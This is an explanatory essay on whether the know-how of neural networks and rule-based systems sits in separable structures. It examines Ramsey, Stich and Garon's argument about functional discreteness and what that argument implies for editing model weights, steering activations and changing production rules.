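# Whether a System's Know-How Sits in Separable Data Structures, and What That Means for Editing Its Behaviour

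## What know-how, data structures and editing mean here

Some computer systems store what they need for a task as separate entries or rules, which a person can read and change one at a time. Others, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, store it in millions or billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted together. The difference matters most when a program does one thing badly and an engineer wants to find the part responsible and change it without affecting anything else the program does. The philosopher William Ramsey has argued that older, symbol-based systems keep what they know in separable structures and that many neural networks do not. If he is right, whether an engineer can make such a change depends a good deal on the kind of system.

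Suppose a system answers "Paris" when someone asks for the capital of France. It holds a table with a row for each country, and a short look-up routine that finds the row whose first cell matches the country in the question and prints the second cell. If somebody had typed "Lyon" into the French row, overwriting that one cell would fix the error. The row for Japan doesn't affect the answer about France, which anyone can confirm by reading the routine. If the routine instead printed the cell one row too low, every answer would be wrong, and the routine itself would need fixing, because changing the French row would correct the answer for only one country.

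The second system is a neural network that has learned capitals from examples. It has no row for France. The question goes in as a string of numbers, the network multiplies and adds these with its own stored numbers, and the result picks out "Paris". If it picked out "Lyon" instead, the engineer would have no labels on the stored numbers to help find the fault, and a number that helps to produce the French answer may also help to produce the Belgian one. How much the answers share has to be found by experiment on the particular network. As long as both systems answer correctly, you couldn't tell them apart by asking about capitals.

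Engineers who work with language models face the second situation, and some now hand the repair to another AI system. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to make a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without training it further. Astra traced many of the failures to loops, in which the small model repeated the same lines until it ran out of room, and changed 0.016% of the small model's stored numbers. The score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for the same kind of work, reports that models still lack the precision to patch a network without serious collateral damage.

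### Know-how and knowing-that

Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France can usually say so, but people who can ride a bicycle or play the piano often cannot describe what they know, as Drayson points out in *The fragmented mind*. Philosophers since Gilbert Ryle have disputed whether know-how reduces to knowing-that. Intellectualists say that a skilled swimmer knows facts about how to swim in a distinctively practical way, a view Pavese (2020) defends in *Practical Representation*. Piccinini and Hetherington propose the opposite reduction in *Knowing That as Knowing How*, treating knowing-that as a kind of know-how.

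We can repair a machine without settling that dispute. For repair, it is more useful to define know-how broadly, as whatever in a system enables it to perform a task, whether or not it takes the form of statements or rules. Naming capitals is a task, so the French row, the look-up routine and the numbers in the network all count as know-how. Looking for know-how inside a system has a precedent. Drayson describes how Jerry Fodor, in 1968, compared a pianist's skill to a computer's ability to calculate, and ascribed the instructions behind the skill to parts of the system, not to the person as a whole. The broad definition leaves open whether a part that enables a task also stands for anything.

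### Programs, data structures and networks

A program is a set of instructions that a computer carries out. A data structure is an organised item in the computer's memory, such as a table, a list or a family tree, that the system's processes can read, write and use. The same rule can be stored either way. A programmer can write "if the country is France, answer Paris" into the code itself, or put it in a file that the code reads, which makes the rule a data structure. The important property for editing is that one can tell where the item starts and stops, and what reads it.

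For neural networks the basic vocabulary has hardly changed in decades. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, take theirs from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. A network consists of many simple units. Each unit has a numerical activation, which it computes from the activations of the units that feed into it, and each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. Many units also have a bias, a fixed number added to the sum. For a unit with two inputs x₁ and x₂,

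activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where the w's are weights, b is the bias and f is some simple function, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. With inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the activation is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Activations change with every input and vanish once the network has answered. The weights and biases stay the same from one input to the next, so people usually say the network's knowledge is in them. The hidden units lie between the input and output units, and nobody specifies their values. Training sets the weights by presenting an example, comparing the network's output with the desired one, and working out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. It then makes those changes and repeats the process many times.

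Smolensky compares the weights to the program of a conventional computer. In the first capitals system, an engineer can tell a bad entry from a bad look-up routine. In the network, the weights do both jobs, and nothing guarantees that the two can be separated. The network does contain data structures, since its weights are stored in memory as large arrays, and any programmer can read or overwrite every number. But a particular piece of know-how, such as the one about France, may not have its own structure within those arrays.

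### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks built from repeated layers. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) uses a small one, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns each token a vector, here a list of 1,536 numbers, and passes it through 28 layers. Each layer adds a correction to the vector rather than replacing it, and engineers call the running total the residual stream.

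Each layer makes two such corrections. First the attention block adds information from other tokens in the text. Then the feed-forward block (many papers call it the MLP) works on each token's vector separately. Apart from some rescaling, if h is the vector of one token as it enters the layer,

h′ = h + what attention adds
new h = h′ + what the feed-forward block adds

The feed-forward block is the part closest to the simple networks of 1990. It has 8,960 hidden units in each layer, usually called neurons. Neuron number i has an activation aᵢ, which depends on the token and its surroundings, and a fixed list of weights dᵢ, which is the direction in which that neuron pushes the residual stream. The block adds up all the pushes:

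feed-forward output = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a₈₉₆₀d₈₉₆₀

These blocks hold about three quarters of the model's 1.54 billion weights.

When such a model is given the words "The capital of France is", it computes the next token from the vector at the last position, the one for "is". Information about "France" can reach that position only through attention. After the final layer, the model scores each of the roughly 152,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and in the simplest setting it outputs the one with the highest score. If that token is "Paris", attention and feed-forward blocks in many layers may have contributed to the result.

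### Three ways to change behaviour

The most direct method is to rewrite stored symbols, as with the French row. This requires a system that has such symbols and uses them, but it need not be an old-fashioned program. Kim's *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code* describes a language model that draws on large frozen tables of text statistics and takes in new facts through a separate edit layer, with no training. After 10,000 edits in a row, it answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases correctly, and 98.2% of its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. With further training on the same facts instead, the model recalled at most 36.3% of them and became much worse at predicting ordinary text. These scores measure question answering and do not show whether the model also draws the right conclusions from a new fact.

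An engineer can instead change the weights. The usual way is fine-tuning, which means more training on chosen examples and can alter every weight. Model editing changes the weights so that a chosen fact or behaviour changes and others do not. According to Koltcov and colleagues, researchers in this field assume that a behaviour depends on a small part of the weights, and they count an edit as a success only if the rest stays intact. Spillover is any change an edit causes in behaviour it was not meant to affect.

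Astra's repair of the looping model, which Barry (2026) describes step by step in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, was an edit of this kind. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing a piece of useful reasoning with a looping version of it. It ran all eight through the model, averaged the residual stream over each kind, and took the difference to get a "loop direction", the way the stream moves when the model starts to loop. It then found feed-forward neurons whose push lay partly along that direction, and subtracted six times that part from each neuron's push. A neuron that used to push by 1 towards looping now pushed by 5 away from it. Astra did this to 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron's push consists of 1,024 numbers in this model, so the edit changed 131,072 weights.

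The direction of the edit seems to have mattered. On practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9%, an edit along a random direction scored 12.5%, and the final version scored 55%. Scores on a test of instruction-following also rose, from 21% to 62%, presumably because looping ruins answers of all sorts. This second gain is welcome spillover if the fault was bad mathematics, but an intended effect if the fault was looping. It is also unclear how far Astra understood what it was changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an edit which improves a benchmark may come from search rather than understanding. Barry's account of the logs partly supports this, since Astra needed 15 minutes to find the loop direction but about eight hours of trial and error to choose the neurons and the strength.

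The remaining method, steering, leaves the weights alone and changes activations while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The engineer chooses a concept, finds a direction in the activations that goes with it, often by comparing two contrasting sets of prompts, and adds that direction at certain layers. When the engineer stops adding it, the old behaviour returns. Fine-tuning is much harder to undo. Prompting, which changes only the input, is as easy to undo as steering, but its results vary with the wording. The paper also rates full fine-tuning poorly on specificity, meaning how well a method improves the target without disturbing unrelated behaviour.

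Weight editing and steering are more alike than they look. Zhi Wang and three co-authors at UC San Diego, posting as ZhiW (2026), argue in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that Astra's edit is a special case of steering. The algebra supports this. The edit changes each affected neuron only along the loop direction, so for each token it adds some amount of that direction to the residual stream, depending on how active the changed neurons are. An engineer could leave the weights as they were and add the same vector while the model runs. The success of an edit to a few weights therefore does not by itself show that the fault lay in those weights, which may just have been a convenient place to add the vector.

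### William Ramsey's part in the question

Ramsey came to this subject from psychology. He was a graduate student at the University of California, San Diego, in the mid-1980s, when researchers there were developing connectionist models, as cognitive scientists then called neural networks. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) recalls asking how the nodes and connections in these models were supposed to work as representations, and often getting a shrug and the reply "what else could they be doing?" He later taught at Notre Dame. Leiter Reports' *Ramsey from Notre Dame to Nevada* (2007) announced that he had accepted a post at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and UNLV's *William Ramsey* page lists him as professor and chair.

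The 1990 paper, which Ramsey wrote with the philosopher Stephen Stich and with Joseph Garon, concerns human belief. It argues that common sense treats beliefs as items a person can gain or lose one at a time, and that networks of a certain kind store nothing in that way. If that is right, an engineer who wants to remove one fact from such a network and keep the rest has no separately stored item to remove. *Representation Reconsidered* asks whether the inner parts that scientists call representations actually function as representations. Ramsey's answer is mostly yes for symbol-based theories, where data structures serve as elements of an inner model, and mostly no for the newer theories. This matters for editing because someone can find and change a part without knowing whether it represents anything, just as an electrician can find and replace a fuse without supposing that the fuse is about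 anything. In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey complains that many researchers will call any machinery that produces a performance an implicit representation of the system's know-how, so that even a purely mechanical account of the mind would count as a representational one.

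## Ramsey's claim that stored items are functionally discrete

Ramsey's claim is primarily about the computer models of memory that cognitive scientists built long before neural networks became popular. In a semantic network like those psychologists used in the early 1970s, every stored fact has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts involved. The node for "cats have paws" links to *cat* and to *paw*. A proposition is the content of a statement, and it can be true or false. As Ramsey and colleagues put it, "each proposition is encoded in a functionally discrete way", so a modeller can add or delete one without changing the rest.

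They find the same property in two other families of model. In one family, beliefs are strings of symbols resembling sentences, and the system copies a string from long-term memory into a small working memory when it needs the string. In the other, beliefs are production rules, which are if-then instructions that fire when their conditions hold. During any one task, some stored items are generally active and others dormant. This is a generalization about the models people have built. A programmer could write a symbol-based program so tangled that nobody could safely change one part of it.

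Even a classical system doesn't have a data structure for everything one might say it believes. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that there would be too few data structures for that, so classical theorists distinguish a stored core from the beliefs that depend on it. For example, if a program stores "Paris is the capital of France" and can work out, if asked, that Lyon is not, an engineer will find no entry about Lyon to delete.

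The negative half of the claim covers only neural networks that meet three conditions. First, their storage must be so widely distributed that nobody can isolate the representation of a particular proposition among the units, weights and biases. Second, their hidden units must be "subsymbolic". *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky 1988) describes networks whose numerical variables correspond to features finer than the concepts people consciously use for the task. In one such network, *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich 1994) explains, the code for coffee varies with the scene the coffee appears in. Third, the modeller must offer the network as a theory of thinking itself, not of the hardware on which a symbol-based mind might run. A network fails these conditions if, for example, one unit stands for dogs and another for fur, because a strong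 connection between them could count as the stored belief that dogs have fur. Ramsey and colleagues call such networks localist and leave them out of the argument.

Ramsey's later wording is close to this. Ramsey's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Eliminative Materialism*, describes highly distributed networks as lacking "causally discrete, semantically evaluable data structures" for specific propositions. A structure is "semantically evaluable" if one can ask whether it is true or accurate. In the preface to *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey describes the classical picture of the mind as a computational system with "discrete internal symbols". Ramsey does not claim in any of these passages that every piece of know-how in a classical system has its own structure, or that no neural network has separable parts.

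The contrast matters for repair. Smolensky warns that when a distributed network fails because it represents the world incorrectly, one cannot in general trace the failure to a particular state or component. Stich had already compared the two kinds of system in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, using the example of a man who used to think that a hippie touched a debutante and now thinks otherwise. A symbol-based theorist models this change by adding a negation sign to one stored structure. To get the same change in a network, one retrains it to answer no instead of yes, which readjusts weights throughout. Usually no stable group of units stands for the proposition both before and after retraining.

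### Localised, discrete, separately active

Ramsey and colleagues use "functionally discrete" for more than one property, and anyone interested in editing needs to keep these apart.

An item is physically localised if it occupies a small, identifiable part of the system, as the row for France does in a table of capitals. It is functionally discrete if someone could add, remove or change it without changing the others, wherever it is physically stored. It has separate causal activity if, on a given occasion, it can contribute to the behaviour while another stored item stays idle, or the reverse.

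A word processor shows that an item can be functionally discrete without being localised. The computer may store a sentence as linked pieces scattered over many memory addresses, and a person looking at the raw contents of memory would struggle to find it. Yet someone who knew the system well enough could erase only that sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate functional discreteness in people with Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. By common sense, this is perfectly possible. They allow that Henry couldn't have had the belief without knowing about cars, keys and refrigerators, and that learning where the keys are often brings other beliefs with it. Egan thinks the example needs more qualification. In her version, Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, and so also loses the beliefs that he unplugged something and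 that nobody can reach him by telephone. "The other items" must therefore mean only the beliefs that don't follow from the item in question. An engineer who changes a fact in a language model similarly has to say which other answers ought to change with it.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates how beliefs can be causally active separately. The butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train no longer runs, and he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief alone would have been enough for him to reach that conclusion. On the common-sense view, there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the belief about the train, or both.

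A system can also have one of these properties without another in other ways. A company's software might store the tax rate at a single address that both the payroll program and the invoicing program read. Payroll's tax rate is then fully localised, but nobody can change it without changing the invoices. A committee that decides everything by adding up its members' votes can lose one member and leave the others as they were, so its members are functionally discrete, but every member who votes contributes to the decision.

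Storage is distributed if each item is spread over many places, and superpositional if the same places also hold many other items. The word processor's sentence is distributed but not superposed, since each address belongs to only one sentence at a time. Haybron (2000), in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks*, argues that if there is a problem with explaining a network's behaviour by selected stored items, the cause is superposition, not distribution. The same seems true of editing. An item spread over a thousand places is tedious to remove, but if each place also holds parts of fifty other items, removing it may damage all of them.

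### Network A and Network B

Ramsey and colleagues illustrated their point with a tiny network, Network A, which they trained to tell true statements about animals from false ones. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 64 weights from inputs to hidden units and four from hidden units to the output. The hidden and output units each have a bias, so training adjusts 73 numbers in total.

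Each statement goes in as sixteen zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the property.

| Statement | Animal | Property | Correct answer | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true | A and B |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true | A and B |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false | A and B |
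| Cats have legs | 11001100 | 00111100 | true | neither |
| Fish have eggs | 11110000 | 11001000 | true | B only |

Network A learned sixteen statements, ten true and six false. Training stopped once the output was consistently above 0.9 for the true ones and below 0.1 for the false ones. The network had only four hidden units, too few for each statement to have its own. Each answer depends on many weights, biases and hidden units, and each of these contributes to many statements. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "simply makes no sense to ask" whether the stored version of a particular proposition played a causal role in an answer.

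The network also correctly judged some statements that were not in its training set. It accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales". The animal codes did not help it group cats with dogs, because all three codes are equally far apart, differing from each other in exactly four of their eight digits. Any similarity had to come from the training statements, in which both cats and dogs have fur, paws and fleas. The network has no entry for "Cats have legs" that an engineer could look up and change, and whatever produces that answer also produces others.

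Network B went through the same training as Network A, with one statement added, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, one could point to the addition. Ramsey and his co-authors report that between Networks A and B "the differences are many and widespread", and that no set of differences corresponds to the added proposition. Both networks hold the information that dogs have fur, as would any number of others with slightly different training sets. Ramsey and his co-authors conclude that these networks share no feature, describable in terms of units and weights, that could figure in a scientific law about them all. Common sense, by contrast, treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a real psychological kind. For an engineer, the conclusion would mean that learning how to remove a fact from one network does not show how to remove it from another.

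However, the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. Networks A and B come from two complete training runs, which can produce different weights everywhere even if a small change to the first network would have been enough. The published codes show that a small change would have been enough here. The ninth and tenth input units, the first two of the property half, are zero in all sixteen original statements, so the eight weights leading from them have no influence on those sixteen answers. The code for eggs switches both units on, so changing these weights can alter the answer to a statement about eggs without affecting the original sixteen.

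Someone could therefore add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by changing only the four weights from the ninth unit, one for each hidden unit. If wᵢ is the weight from input unit i to a given hidden unit, the change is

new w₉ = w₁₁ + w₁₂ − w₁₀ − w₁₃

Eggs switch on units 9, 10 and 13 in the property half, and scales switch on 11 and 12. After the change, every hidden unit receives the same total for eggs as for scales, whatever the animal, so the network gives the same output for "Fish have eggs" as for "Fish have scales", above 0.9. The sixteen old outputs don't change. The output for "Dogs have eggs" is also false, as it is for "Dogs have scales".

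This is an accident of the coding. If eggs had shared all their input units with the other properties, there would have been no spare weights to use, so the example doesn't refute the general point about distributed storage. But it does mean that widespread differences between two trained networks can't show that adding a proposition requires widespread change.

### The argument about belief

Ramsey and colleagues built these networks to find out what would follow for human belief if minds worked in a similar way, not to learn about editing. They use the name "propositional modularity" for the common-sense view that beliefs, desires and the like are "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in producing behaviour and other mental states.

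1. Common sense is committed to propositional modularity.
2. A widely distributed, subsymbolic network contains no states of that kind.
3. So nothing in such a network is a plausible candidate for being a belief.
4. If a better theory replaces an old one and contains nothing with which the old theory's entities could be identified, those entities do not exist.
5. So if networks of this kind turn out to be the best account of human belief and memory, there are no beliefs.

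Line 4 needs care because scientists often replace a theory but keep the things it was about. Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but nobody concludes that Ptolemy's planets don't exist. Scientists did conclude that caloric, the fluid Lavoisier and others thought was responsible for heat, doesn't exist, because nothing in the later theory of molecular motion was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that they have no general test for telling these cases apart, and that the verdict is a judgment call.

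The conclusion in line 5 is a conditional, and Ramsey and his co-authors do not argue that its "if" part is true. In 1990 they thought it was too early to say how such models would fare. A reader who is certain that people have beliefs can use the same conditional to conclude that the mind is not a network of this sort, and they expected some well-known critics of neural networks to do so. If someone objects that toy networks could never scale up to human memory, they can reply that this would make the "if" part false but would not refute the conditional.

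For editing, only line 2 matters, since an engineer can remove a fact from a network without deciding whether to call it a belief.

### Could the separate items be hidden?

Several people objected that the networks might contain functionally discrete items after all, in a form that is hard to see. Ramsey and colleagues discuss three versions of the objection.

One version of the objection compares the network to a word processor. A casual look at the computer's memory would not reveal the sentences stored there, though each can be erased separately, and a casual look at the network's 73 weights and biases might be just as uninformative. Ramsey and his co-authors admit that they have no argument that such a hidden encoding is impossible, and they write that if somebody discovered one, "our argument would be seriously undermined". They add that the burden is on the critic to give some reason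 to think the encoding is likely, not merely possible.

In 1990, that was a fair reply to a mere possibility. But it means line 2 rests on nobody having found hidden items in networks that few people had searched. The claim about networks is therefore empirical. It could be true of Network A but false of a large language model, where evidence of hidden separable parts would count directly against it.

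Another version of the objection is that propositions may be stored in the activations of the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. One can treat these as the coordinates of a point in four-dimensional space. Each statement has its own point, which may be the stored proposition.

Ramsey and his coauthors reject the suggestion that a network's activation patterns are its stored beliefs, because beliefs outlast activations. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when you weren't thinking about it. A network has only one pattern of activation at a time, and it has the pattern for a given statement only while it is processing that statement. This seems decisive against treating the patterns as stored beliefs, but it is no objection to steering, which works on activations while they last.

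The remaining version identifies the belief with the network's disposition to produce the pattern. A disposition lasts even when nothing triggers it. A sugar cube is soluble before it touches water, and Network A is likewise always disposed to go to a certain point if it receives "Dogs have fur". Ramsey and his co-authors reply by returning to the Clouseau example. A network may be disposed to respond in one way to a statement about the hotel and in another way to a statement about the train. When it responds to a third statement, about the butler, they see no way to make sense of saying that one of those other dispositions was at work and the other was not. The dispositions all come from the same weights and are "functionally inseparable".

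This reply concerns separate causal activity. Even if it works as an answer about belief, it gives no reason to think that one distributed disposition can't be changed without changing the rest. In the committee example, all the members affect every decision, but one can still dismiss any of them. Similarly, the four-weight change to Network A gives the network a new disposition and leaves sixteen others unchanged.

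### What the critics dispute

Much of the published criticism is about line 2, and in particular about how one gets from a network's structure to a conclusion about causes. Egan agrees that many networks lack discrete, identifiable parts for individual propositions. It does not follow, she argues, that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role, unless only a discrete part can be a cause, and Ramsey and colleagues never argue for that. Her analogy is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat it as a distinct item with a distinct effect, even though the chemical structure that realises it may have no special place in the laws of biochemistry. (The example is a little unlucky, since biochemists had traced the disease to a single altered amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s, but the logical point doesn't depend on it.)

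Egan's objection works against the claim that distributed representations do nothing. It is less clear that it helps with Clouseau, where the question is whether one representation can be causally active while another, stored in the same weights, is not. Forster and Saidel (1994) address this question in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*. They take the argument to assume that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, so is every other representation encoded in them, and they offer a network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation. Ramsey replied that the network's causally discrete features are not truly distributed, and that its distributed features are not really discrete. Any counterexample must contain items that are both distributed and causally discrete,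 because a network with some items of each kind would not refute the argument.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which beliefs are active without finding a separate part for each. Stich describes the proposal and replies to it in *Do True Believers Exist?* According to Clark, a belief helped to cause an action if the agent would not have acted without it. For example, someone sees a car crash and dials 999. The belief that there had been a crash helped to cause the call, since they would not have called without it, but they would have called without the belief that cats have fur, so that belief was not a cause.

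Stich replies that the test fails when another cause would have produced the same result. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train. Had he lacked it, he might well have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly count the belief about the train as unused. Stich adds that such cases are common, since people often have several ways to reach one conclusion. Experimenters who disable part of a network face the same problem. If the behaviour survives, the part may have been unused, or it may have been producing the behaviour until a backup took over.

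Other critics attack line 1, the account of common sense. Egan grants that ordinary people think of beliefs as inner causes, but denies that they have any view about how those causes are built. She notes that children have the concepts of belief and desire by six or seven, and that there is no evidence they have also formed opinions about inner architecture. On this view, hardly any discovery about the brain could refute common sense, short of something like finding out that most people are robots under remote control.

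In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents a similar thought as a dilemma. Common sense may require only that something in the head implements beliefs, as paper transactions implement exchanges of money. A network could do this, so there would be no conflict. Or common sense may require the underlying machinery to be divided up as beliefs are. Distributed networks would conflict with that requirement, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that common sense imposes it.

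Corbí (1993), in *Classical and Connectionist Models*, takes an intermediate position. It makes sense to say that one belief caused an action and another did not, but a belief explains an action only against a large background of other beliefs, desires and skills. If that background changed enough, the belief's content and effects would change too. On this view beliefs are moderately discrete, and Corbí thinks networks could match that. A network might consist of several loosely connected modules, and it might store most new inputs with only small changes to its existing connections. This last suggestion is the most interesting in the debate for editing, because one can measure how small the changes are and how much else they disturb, both of which will depend on the network.

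Stich came to doubt line 4. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he considers how one might get from the premise that common sense is wrong about beliefs in many ways to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything the theory claims about them, then even a few mistakes in the theory would mean that those things don't exist, and almost anything scientists now believe in could turn out not to exist. If a word can refer however wrong the theory is, it is hard to see why "phlogiston" wasn't just an older name for oxygen. Ramsey and colleagues had hoped for an account between these two. Stich now thought that in cases like this there was no correct account to find, so the question whether beliefs exist may have no determinate answer. By 1994 he was also complaining that philosophers, himself included, had been deciding what ordinary people think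 about belief without doing the experiments needed to find out.

### From beliefs to know-how, and from discreteness to editing

Engineers can edit functionally discrete items cleanly, but this is true by definition. An item is functionally discrete if someone could remove or change it and leave the others alone, which is also what a clean edit is. A claim about clean editing that could turn out false has to start from physical localisation. One such claim is that if an item sits in a small, identifiable part of the system, changing that part will change the item and nothing else. The shared tax rate shows that this is sometimes wrong.

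Knowing that an item is functionally discrete is also not enough to locate it. In Ramsey and colleagues' example, a person can erase the scattered sentence only if they know enough about the system. A network might store a fact so that some exact adjustment to ten thousand weights would remove it and change nothing else. The fact would be functionally discrete, but that wouldn't help an engineer who had no way to find the adjustment.

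Ramsey and colleagues' 1990 argument covers beliefs and memories, and they say it carries over to desires and other states that have propositions as their content. They do not discuss skills, which an engineer may also want to change. Beliefs can be counted by the sentences that express them, so "Dogs have fur" is one item and "Dogs have paws" is another. Know-how often has no such units. In the table of capitals, each row is an item one could change alone, but the look-up routine is know-how too, and without it the program could not answer about any country. One has to decide what the pieces of know-how are before asking whether any of them is functionally discrete, and Ramsey and colleagues give no guidance on how to do that.

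Ramsey later discusses this kind of know-how in *Tacit representation and its problems* (2007), examining the idea that a system's dispositions tacitly represent what it knows and concluding that cognitive scientists should give it up. This conclusion is about representation and leaves open whether an engineer could change one disposition and keep the others. Among the models in the 1990 paper, production systems come closest to connecting know-how with discrete storage, because each rule pairs a condition with an action and so can be both a piece of know-how and a separately stored item.

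## Editing systems whose know-how is written as rules

Production systems are a good test of whether storing know-how separately makes it easy to edit, because nobody disputes that their know-how is in their rules. Each rule is a short piece of text that an engineer can find, read and delete. If deleting one can still disturb seemingly unrelated behaviour, then being able to locate an item and remove it cleanly is not enough to predict what the system will do afterwards.

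### How a production system runs

A production rule pairs a condition with an action. MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, had rules for identifying bacteria. One rule was, roughly, that if a rod-shaped, gram-negative organism turns up in the blood, it is likely to be *E. coli*. According to Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, a rule-based system has three components: the rules, a store of current facts (often called working memory), and an interpreter, which repeats a simple loop.

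1. Match: find the rules whose conditions hold in working memory.
2. Select: if several match, choose one.
3. Fire: carry out that rule's action, which usually changes working memory, and start again.

The loop ends when no rule matches or a rule stops it. Systems differ most in how they select a rule when several match. Some follow a fixed order, some choose the most specific rule, and some give priority to the rule that mentions the most recently changed fact.

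Rules never call each other. One rule can affect another only by changing working memory, so an engineer can add or delete a rule without editing the others. Deleting a procedure from an ordinary program usually breaks it, because other code still calls that procedure. Davis and King suggest removing rules from a production system one after another, and expect many systems to keep behaving reasonably for some time.

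### Three rules for a library

Suppose a library uses three rules to handle returned books. When several rules match, the interpreter chooses the one with the most conditions.

| Rule | If | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Shelving | a book is in the returns bin | move it to the shelf |
| Repair | a book is in the returns bin and it is damaged | move it to the repair room |
| Collection | a book is on the shelf and a reader is waiting for it | email the reader and move the book to the front desk |

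Someone returns an atlas with pages missing, and another reader is waiting for it. The shelving and repair rules both match. The repair rule has more conditions, so it fires and the atlas goes to the repair room. No rule matches after that, so the loop ends.

Then the library closes its repair room, and an engineer deletes the repair rule to stop books being sent there. The next time the atlas comes back, only the shelving rule matches, so the atlas goes on the shelf. On the following cycle the collection rule matches, and the waiting reader gets an email inviting them to pick up a book with pages missing, so the deletion has also changed who gets email.

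The repair rule was functionally discrete, since the engineer removed it without changing the wording of the other two rules. But its effects were not separable in the same way, and removing it caused spillover even though the system has no weights. The shelving rule now fires in a case where it didn't before, which causes the collection rule to fire too.

Davis and King call the source of the problem "implicit context". The shelving rule was meant only for undamaged books, but it did not need that condition while the repair rule dealt with damaged ones. The engineer could add "and it is not damaged" to the shelving rule, and the atlas would then stay in the bin until somebody noticed it. But if every general rule has to list its exceptions, adding an exception means also rewriting the general rule, which removes much of the convenience of separate rules.

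Rules in real systems depended on context in the same way. The psychologist Allen Newell built several models of how people search their memory for a symbol, and some behaved very differently even though they differed only in the order of two rules. Davis and King also describe a set of five rules that adds single digits. If the fifth rule came first, the system would not add. In these cases part of the know-how is in the order of the rules, so an engineer who checked each rule separately would miss an error in that order.

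### Statements or procedures

In the early 1970s, AI researchers argued about whether to give programs their knowledge as statements or as procedures. Kirsh (1983) explains in *Representation and Rationality* that a declarative representation asserts a fact outright, while a procedure is a recipe for action that often leaves its knowledge unstated. Supporters of declarative storage thought it easier to modify, because one can add or correct a statement without deciding in advance how the program will use it. DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules, gives them some support. Its developers first wrote it as procedures, found the result too inflexible, and rewrote the whole system as production rules.

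Much of the case for procedures came from Terry Winograd. His *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974) describes SHRDLU, a program that moved toy blocks in a simulated world and talked about what it was doing. In a 1975 passage that Kirsh quotes, Winograd considers what such a program must know about lifting. If the programmer makes sure that the lifting procedure runs only on blocks with nothing on top of them, then lifting one block never disturbs the others, and nobody has to write this down. A declarative system needs a statement that if block Y is on block Z, and you lift a third block X that has nothing on it, then Y is still on Z. It must also use that statement every time a question about Y and Z comes up.

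The argument for the procedural system is a good one about economy, but it doesn't address modification. Suppose some of the blocks become magnetic, so that lifting one may drag its neighbours along. In the declarative system, an engineer can correct the statement that lifting a block doesn't move the others. In the procedural system, that assumption follows from how the programmer arranged the calls, so the engineer would have to work out which parts of the program depend on it.

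Proceduralists argued more convincingly that the pieces of a skill interact even when they are written down separately. Winograd observed in 1975 that in a production system "all interaction is forced through a very narrow channel", namely working memory. A programmer can still pass arbitrarily complicated messages through that channel. If one rule writes a symbol that only one other rule recognises, the first rule in effect calls the second, as a procedure would, and deleting the second leaves the first writing a message that nothing reads. Thomas Moran used symbols of this kind in a production system that modelled mental imagery, and found the program very hard to alter: "one little slip with a tag and it goes off the track".

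Davis and King, who broadly favoured rules, concede that a rule base is often harder to follow than the equivalent procedure. Reading the rules gives a good idea of what the system may know, but not of how it will behave. For example, it is obvious at a glance that an ordinary loop adds two numbers, but not that the equivalent five rules do. The declarativists therefore seem to have been right that a separate item is easier to change, but the proceduralists also seem to have been right that this doesn't make the effects of the change easier to predict.

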